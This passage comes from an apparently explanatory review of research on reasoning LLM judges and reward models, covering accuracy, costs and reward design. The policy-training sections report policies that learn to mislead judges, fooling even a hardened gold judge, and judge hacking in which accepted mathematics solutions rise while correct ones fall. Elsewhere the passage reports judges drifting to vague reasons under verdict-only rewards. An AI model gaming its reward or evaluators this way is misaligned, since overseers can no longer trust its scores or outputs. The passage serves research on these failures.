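FutureProof was negative for all nine judges, ranging from −0.9 to −6.2 points and averaging −3.6. But the untrained models also did worse on the stronger models' responses, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, with an average of 3.5. Most of the drop may be because the pairs are harder. A strong model gets easy problems right every time, so its mistakes, and the pairs built from them, come from harder problems.

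RefreshAdvantage is better evidence of ageing because it compares two judges on the same pairs. It was positive in all nine cases, ranging from 0.3 to 7.6 points and averaging 4.1. Judges trained on strong responses were also about 1 point worse on average on weak responses, so matching the training responses to the test responses helped, and the strong responses were not simply better training material. Singh and colleagues report similar patterns on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields.

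They also trained old judges for one more round on strong responses, and concluded that this removed most of the advantage of starting afresh. That conclusion is inconsistent with the raw accuracies. On strong responses, the updated judges were 0 to 3.3 points better than the old ones but still about 4 points worse than those trained afresh. The figures in the paper that seem to show this gap vanishing actually match the updated judges' gains over the old ones. The updated judges had only one pass over the strong responses, while those trained afresh had three, so longer updating might close the gap.

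Singh and colleagues found that judges were less accurate on unseen questions than on new responses to training questions in 17 of 18 cases, by an average of about 5 points and at most 10.2. Difficulty can't explain this difference, because the untrained models did almost equally well on both sets. The judges had probably learned some of the answers during training. The unseen questions came from the same collection of mathematics problems as the training questions, so questions from a different source could lower accuracy more.

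Explanations therefore don't fully protect a judge from either kind of shift. But Singh and colleagues didn't train scalar models on the same pairs, so we can't tell whether reasoning judges become outdated faster or more slowly than scalar models. Their judges also learned from another model's explanations, and training with reinforcement learning might produce different results.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

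A judge may choose the right response without having checked anything. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by comparing judges' reasons with those in the human critiques in HelpSteer3. GPT-5 split each critique into separate, specific reasons. A judge then gave its five main reasons, and another language model matched them with the human ones, using each reason at most once. The judge's rationale consistency is the share of human reasons that were matched, averaged over the examples.

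OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models chose the right response. o3's rationale was that the other response broke the limit and left out the product's name, while o3-mini's cited the chosen response's emojis and a heading that mentioned the limit.

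The best of 19 models had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. A low score doesn't prove that a judge's reasons are bad, because annotators don't list every valid reason. But the scores were almost identical when two different language models did the matching.

Wang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train judges on HelpSteer3. When they rewarded only the verdict, rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21. It fell more, from 0.24 to 0.17, on creative-writing pairs labelled by different annotators. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Checking evidence takes effort and earns no extra reward, so training gradually replaced it with vaguer reasons that led to the same verdicts. They call this "deceptive alignment", but a judge can drift this way without intending to deceive.

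Their remedy multiplies the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons:

reward = verdict (0 or 1) × average precision of the reasons.

Average precision is higher when the judge finds more of the human reasons and lists them earlier. If annotators gave two reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match them, the precision is 1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second. The judge's reward is the average, 0.83, if its verdict is right and zero if it is wrong. Rewarding the reasons alone didn't work, because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

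With the combined reward, rationale consistency rose to 0.37 on HelpSteer3 and 0.25 on creative writing. Judges given the two kinds of reward chose the right response about equally often during training, but not on unfamiliar benchmarks.

| Judge and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
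| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

This is direct evidence that preference labels don't fully determine how a judge reasons, and that a judge's reasoning affects how well it generalises. The earlier work on human critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs found a much smaller gain with a weaker judge. The extra reward also requires annotators to write down specific reasons, because a choice between two responses doesn't include them.

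### Labels and computing costs

Reasoning judges can get more from a small set of labels. The 14-billion-parameter judge in the table was trained only on HelpSteer3 verdicts. It scored 5 points higher on RM-Bench and 1 point higher on JudgeBench than NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter scalar model, which was trained on the same dataset. But the judge started from a newer language model that was already good at reasoning, so its lead isn't due only to the labels and the method.

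A generative model can also reduce the number of labels needed, even if it doesn't reason before deciding. After training on its 400,000 general pairs, GRAM needed only 3,000 labelled comparisons of summaries to reach 75.6% accuracy on that task. A reward model trained on all 92,000 available comparisons reached 77.8%. Much of the reduction depends on whether the general data already resembles the new task. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 labelled summary pairs, GRAM reached 71.6% when its unlabelled data included summaries and 67.4% when it didn't. An ordinary reward model trained on the same 5,000 pairs reached 56.5%.

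A reasoning judge needs fewer labels but more computation, because it needs a separate step for every token it writes. Lee and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tokens per evaluation. Training also took a lot of computation, with eight evaluations for each of 43,201 examples, or about 346,000 in total.

Pairwise judging multiplies the compute needed when there are many candidates. A scalar model scores 16 responses in 16 passes. A knockout tournament in which the judge checks both orders and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning each time takes 30,000 tokens, and comparing every pair in both orders would take 240,000. A judge that evaluates the whole list at once avoids most of these comparisons, and GRAM avoids the reasoning by using the probability of a single token as its verdict.

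### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the tests measure different things. Reasoning helps most when a response is right or wrong and the judge can work out which. It helps less when the judge must decide how formal an answer the user wants, and RMGAP contains only comparisons of this kind.

Even when a question has a definite answer, reasoning helps only if the language model can check the answer correctly. The models in Lee and colleagues' experiment had 4 billion parameters and were strong at mathematics. Every version with reasoning beat the scalar model by at least 9 points on mathematics but lost to it by at least 7 points on instruction-following. It is often easy to define what counts as following an instruction, but a small model may miscount words or overlook a requirement, and that mistake can overturn a verdict that would have been right. J1's large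 improvement from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters fits this explanation.

Training data can matter more than design. When the wrong RM-Bench response had the more elaborate style, LatentRM did far better than the scalar model trained on the same examples. But the best scalar model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, trained on about 600 times as many examples, beat LatentRM by 5 points on these comparisons. Reasoning judges seem to need far fewer training examples, at least where they can check the answer themselves.

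## What happens when policies are trained against reasoning judges?

Reasoning judges often do well on fixed pairs of responses, but training a policy against a judge is a harder test. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against judges with and without reasoning and tracked the policies' scores from a stronger gold judge. Policies trained against judges without reasoning ended with low gold scores. Those trained against the best reasoning judges ended with very high gold scores, but these scores did not reflect better responses.

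### A gold judge and its smaller students

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It read a prompt and a response, reasoned at length, and gave a whole-number score from 0 to 9. Smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned from about 164,000 of these scores. The scored responses came from many language models, so the smaller judges' training data included nothing a policy wrote late in training.

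A judge without reasoning learned to output the score directly. A reasoning judge first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score. It then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81,

where 81 is the largest possible squared error. Predicting 6 when the gold judge gave 8 earns 0.95. This second stage mainly reduced badly formatted output, from 5–10% of verdicts to less than 1%, so most of the skill came from imitation.

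Liu and colleagues then trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on about 117,000 other prompts. Each policy wrote eight responses per prompt and trained for up to 1,200 steps, without a KL penalty. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, a judge that put 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 would give a reward of 7.4. The gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

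### How the gold scores changed

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Their gold scores rose for a while and then fell sharply, as in the earlier experiments with scalar reward models. Larger judges led to higher peaks and a later fall, but the fall still happened even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Adding a KL penalty with that judge did not prevent it at any of the four weights tried.

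Policies trained against reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters also approached the maximum score, but their gold scores kept rising. Progress was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge was too weak to sustain this rise. Gold scores for policies trained against it eventually fell, though less than with non-reasoning judges.

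Comparing variants of the judges helps locate the cause. The table gives each judge's chance-corrected agreement with the gold judge on responses like those in its training data. A score of 100 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
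| 4 billion, reasoning, no imitation stage | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8 billion, imitated reasoning, 43 tokens | 79.9 | Fell more than with 200 tokens |
| 8 billion, imitated reasoning, 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below the longest reasoning on average |
| 4 billion, imitated long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, imitated long reasoning, 982 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |

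The rubrics were scoring criteria that the gold judge wrote for each prompt. With them, the judge that did not reason had the highest agreement in the table, but policies trained against it still failed in the same way. Longer reasoning helped. The most informative comparison is between the two judges with 4 billion parameters, whose agreement differs by less than a point. Both reasoned, but only the one that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning produced policies whose gold scores stayed high.

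### Did the responses get better?

Liu and colleagues read responses from the high-scoring policies and found that the policies had learned to mislead the judges instead of answering better.

The gold judge gave these responses high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to guard against the problem. A different judge also gave them high scores. With GPT-4.1 judging the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The two Qwen policies scored lower than the Llama policy on that benchmark.

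Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising a judge's reasoning is more effective than supervising only its scores, but the table has another possible explanation. A small judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may also pick up its weaknesses. A policy that exploits the small judge would then exploit the gold judge too and get a higher gold score. A judge trained without that reasoning probably has different weaknesses, so a policy that exploits them would get a lower gold score. The gold scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

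When the gold judge is itself a model, a collapse in its score while the training judge's score rises therefore shows that the policy has found something on which the two judges disagree. But if both scores rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found a weakness the judges share. Only people, or some other check that the policy cannot influence, can determine which happened.

The choice of gold judge may even determine which kind of judge looks best. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found the opposite ranking in creative writing. Its gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that gave verdicts without reasoning. This judge was trained on 21,000 pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes and matched 79% of held-out rankings. Smaller judges were trained on its verdicts and then chose between pairs of responses from the current policy,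 which was trained on those choices with DPO.

Reasoning judges were more accurate than non-reasoning judges on fixed pairs at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained against the non-reasoning judge reached a higher peak gold rating. When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained against the non-reasoning judge peaked at 961, while the one trained against the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. More training could also make a reasoning judge more accurate on fixed pairs but worse at training policies.

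In both studies, the judges that did best under the gold judge reached their verdicts the same way it did. Liu and colleagues used a gold judge that reasoned, and the judges that imitated its reasoning did best. Raychev and colleagues used one that did not reason, and judges without reasoning did best. This match may explain the different results, but the studies also used different tasks and training algorithms. Still, a smaller follow-up by Raychev and colleagues with another model as evaluator was inconclusive, which suggests that the ranking depends at least partly on the evaluator.

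School mathematics avoids the problem because the answers are known. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. In one case, the share of held-out solutions that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. Rewarding the larger policy for correct answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so it could have improved with a better reward. Wang did not test reasoning judges.

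### Comparing responses under written criteria

Much of the work on reasoning judges concerns how to turn their verdicts into rewards. A judge that compares two responses picks the better one, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each response. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gets that number from explicit criteria. Its judge is an ordinary language model with no extra training. The judge follows a written guide that people can edit, which specifies how to choose criteria and which faults are unacceptable.

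For each pair, the judge lists the main differences between the responses, chooses criteria that fit those differences, and gives each criterion a weight w. It then gives a verdict v on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). A program outside the judge combines them:

score = (sum of w × v) / (sum of w).

Suppose accuracy has weight 3, completeness 2 and tone 1. A response that is slightly more accurate than the reference, equally complete and much worse in tone scores (3 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × (−2)) / 6, or about 0.17. The developer can see that the worse tone cancelled most of the response's lead in accuracy. During training, the reference for each prompt is one of the policy's own responses, chosen at random. Programs also check requirements such as length and format, and add to or subtract from the reward.

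If the judge favours the wrong thing, a developer can edit the guide instead of collecting new preference pairs and retraining. Jia and colleagues improved their general guide with an automated search that proposed edits and kept the versions with which the judge best matched human labels on about 2,000 pairs. With a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge, this raised the RewardBench 2 score from 85.4 to 90.7. The search needed few labels, but the judge had already learned a great deal from its earlier training.

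They then trained the same policy on the same prompts with three different rewards.

| Test | Scalar reward model | Written criteria, each response scored alone | Written criteria, responses compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

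Comparing responses worked better than scoring them one at a time, although both versions used the same principles. The gain over the scalar model is uneven. JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model can act as a judge, accounts for nearly three quarters of it, and the score on EQ-Bench fell by a point. IFEval and IFScale test instruction-following with automatic checks, so those gains do not depend on a model's grading. But the reward also included automatic checks, and some of those gains may come from them rather than from the judge's criteria.

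The judge also gave conflicting verdicts more often on the policy's responses than on benchmark pairs. It compared each pair in both orders, and the system recorded a tie if the verdicts conflicted. Ties rose from about 30% of comparisons at the start of training to 45% by step 70, then levelled off. On fixed test sets, the same judge produced only 6% to 21% ties. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to the similarity of responses from a single policy. A judge's accuracy on varied pairs therefore overstates how often it can separate the responses it compares in training. The tie rate does not show whether the judge's remaining verdicts are right.

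### Rewards from rankings

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses only the order in which a judge ranks responses. The usual alternative, as in GRAM, is to use the probability of the verdict as the reward. This works poorly after written reasoning, because the reasoning has usually settled the verdict by then. In a judge trained to rate single responses, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, so two good responses may get almost the same reward even if one is clearly better.

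Their method, RRC, counts wins instead. In one version, the judge compares every pair among the policy's eight responses to a prompt, and each response gets

reward = 0.1 × number of wins.

A response that beats five of the other seven gets 0.5. In the other version, the judge compares each response with eight "anchors", which a fixed policy wrote before training. The judge can also vote several times on each comparison, and the majority decides.

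The researchers trained a scalar and a generative reward model, each with 8 billion parameters, on the human labels in HelpSteer3. They then used both to train a Llama policy that reasons before answering.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 | not applicable |
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 8.2 hours |
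| Verdict probability | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 10.5 hours |
| Wins over the policy's other responses | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 13.2 hours |
| Wins over anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 10.6 hours |
| Wins over anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 11.8 hours |

Using the judge's probabilities was barely better than using the scalar model, and it was worse on two of these three tests. Counting wins improved results on all three. Extra computation does not explain the whole gain. In a comparison that used 3-billion-parameter reward models and equal numbers of queries, counting wins among the policy's responses reached 36.4% on AlpacaEval 2, while majority voting without rankings reached 32.8%.

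The comparison with the scalar model is less controlled, because the generative model also learned from the annotators' written explanations. Language models judged the two chat tests, and Liu and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about such scores. The mathematics test has known answers, so the gain of almost 6 points over the scalar model on that test is more reassuring. Wang and colleagues saved each policy every 100 steps and reported the version that did best on a validation set judged by GPT-4o, so their results do not show whether quality fell later in training.

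The choice of opponents affects training as the policy's responses shift. Fixed anchors provide a stable standard, but once every response beats all eight anchors, they all get a reward of 0.8 and the policy learns nothing more. Comparing the policy's own responses with each other still separates better ones from worse ones. However, the eight responses to a prompt always share 28 wins, so the average reward cannot show whether the policy as a whole is improving or getting worse.

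### The cost of judging one training batch

Suppose a batch has 128 prompts of 100 tokens each, with eight 400-token responses per prompt, or 1,024 responses in total. Suppose also that a judge generates 982 tokens of reasoning per verdict, the average for the long-reasoning judge of Liu and colleagues. A scalar model processes each prompt-response pair once, which comes to 512,000 input tokens, and generates no tokens.

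Comparing all pairs takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 verdicts per prompt, or 3,584 for the batch. For each verdict, the judge reads 900 tokens (a prompt and two responses) and writes 982, for a total of 6.7 million tokens across the batch. The table shows the same calculation for the other methods, assuming the judge is the same size as the scalar model.

| Method | Verdicts | Tokens written | Tokens read and written, relative to the scalar model |
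|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | none | none | 1 |
| Reasoning judge, each response scored alone | 1,024 | 1.0 million | 3 |
| One reference from the same group, both orders | 1,792 | 1.8 million | 7 |
| All pairs | 3,584 | 3.5 million | 13 |
| Eight anchors | 8,192 | 8.0 million | 30 |

Eight votes per comparison would raise the anchor method's output to 64 million tokens. The ratios also understate the delay, since writing tokens is slower than reading them. Shorter reasoning would reduce the output. At 43 tokens per verdict, comparing all pairs would take only 154,000 written tokens, but of the three reasoning lengths that Liu and colleagues compared, the shortest produced verdicts that agreed least with the gold judge's.

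Using anchors takes fewer comparisons than comparing all pairs only when there are few anchors or many responses, although Wang and colleagues present anchors as the more efficient option. With eight responses per prompt, anchors need fewer comparisons only if there are three or fewer of them. Eight anchors need 64 comparisons per prompt, against 28 for all pairs. The number of comparisons therefore cannot explain why the anchor version trained faster in their experiments, even including the hour spent writing the anchors.

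The measured training times rise much less than the token counts because developers can run judges on separate hardware while the policy is still generating responses. Liu and colleagues used as many graphics processors to host their reasoning judges as to train the policy. Even so, training took about six times as long with a judge that compared pairs of responses as with one that scored each response separately. Jia and colleagues ran their judge on 128 processors, and scoring still took 45% of each training step, compared with 33% for generating the policy's responses.
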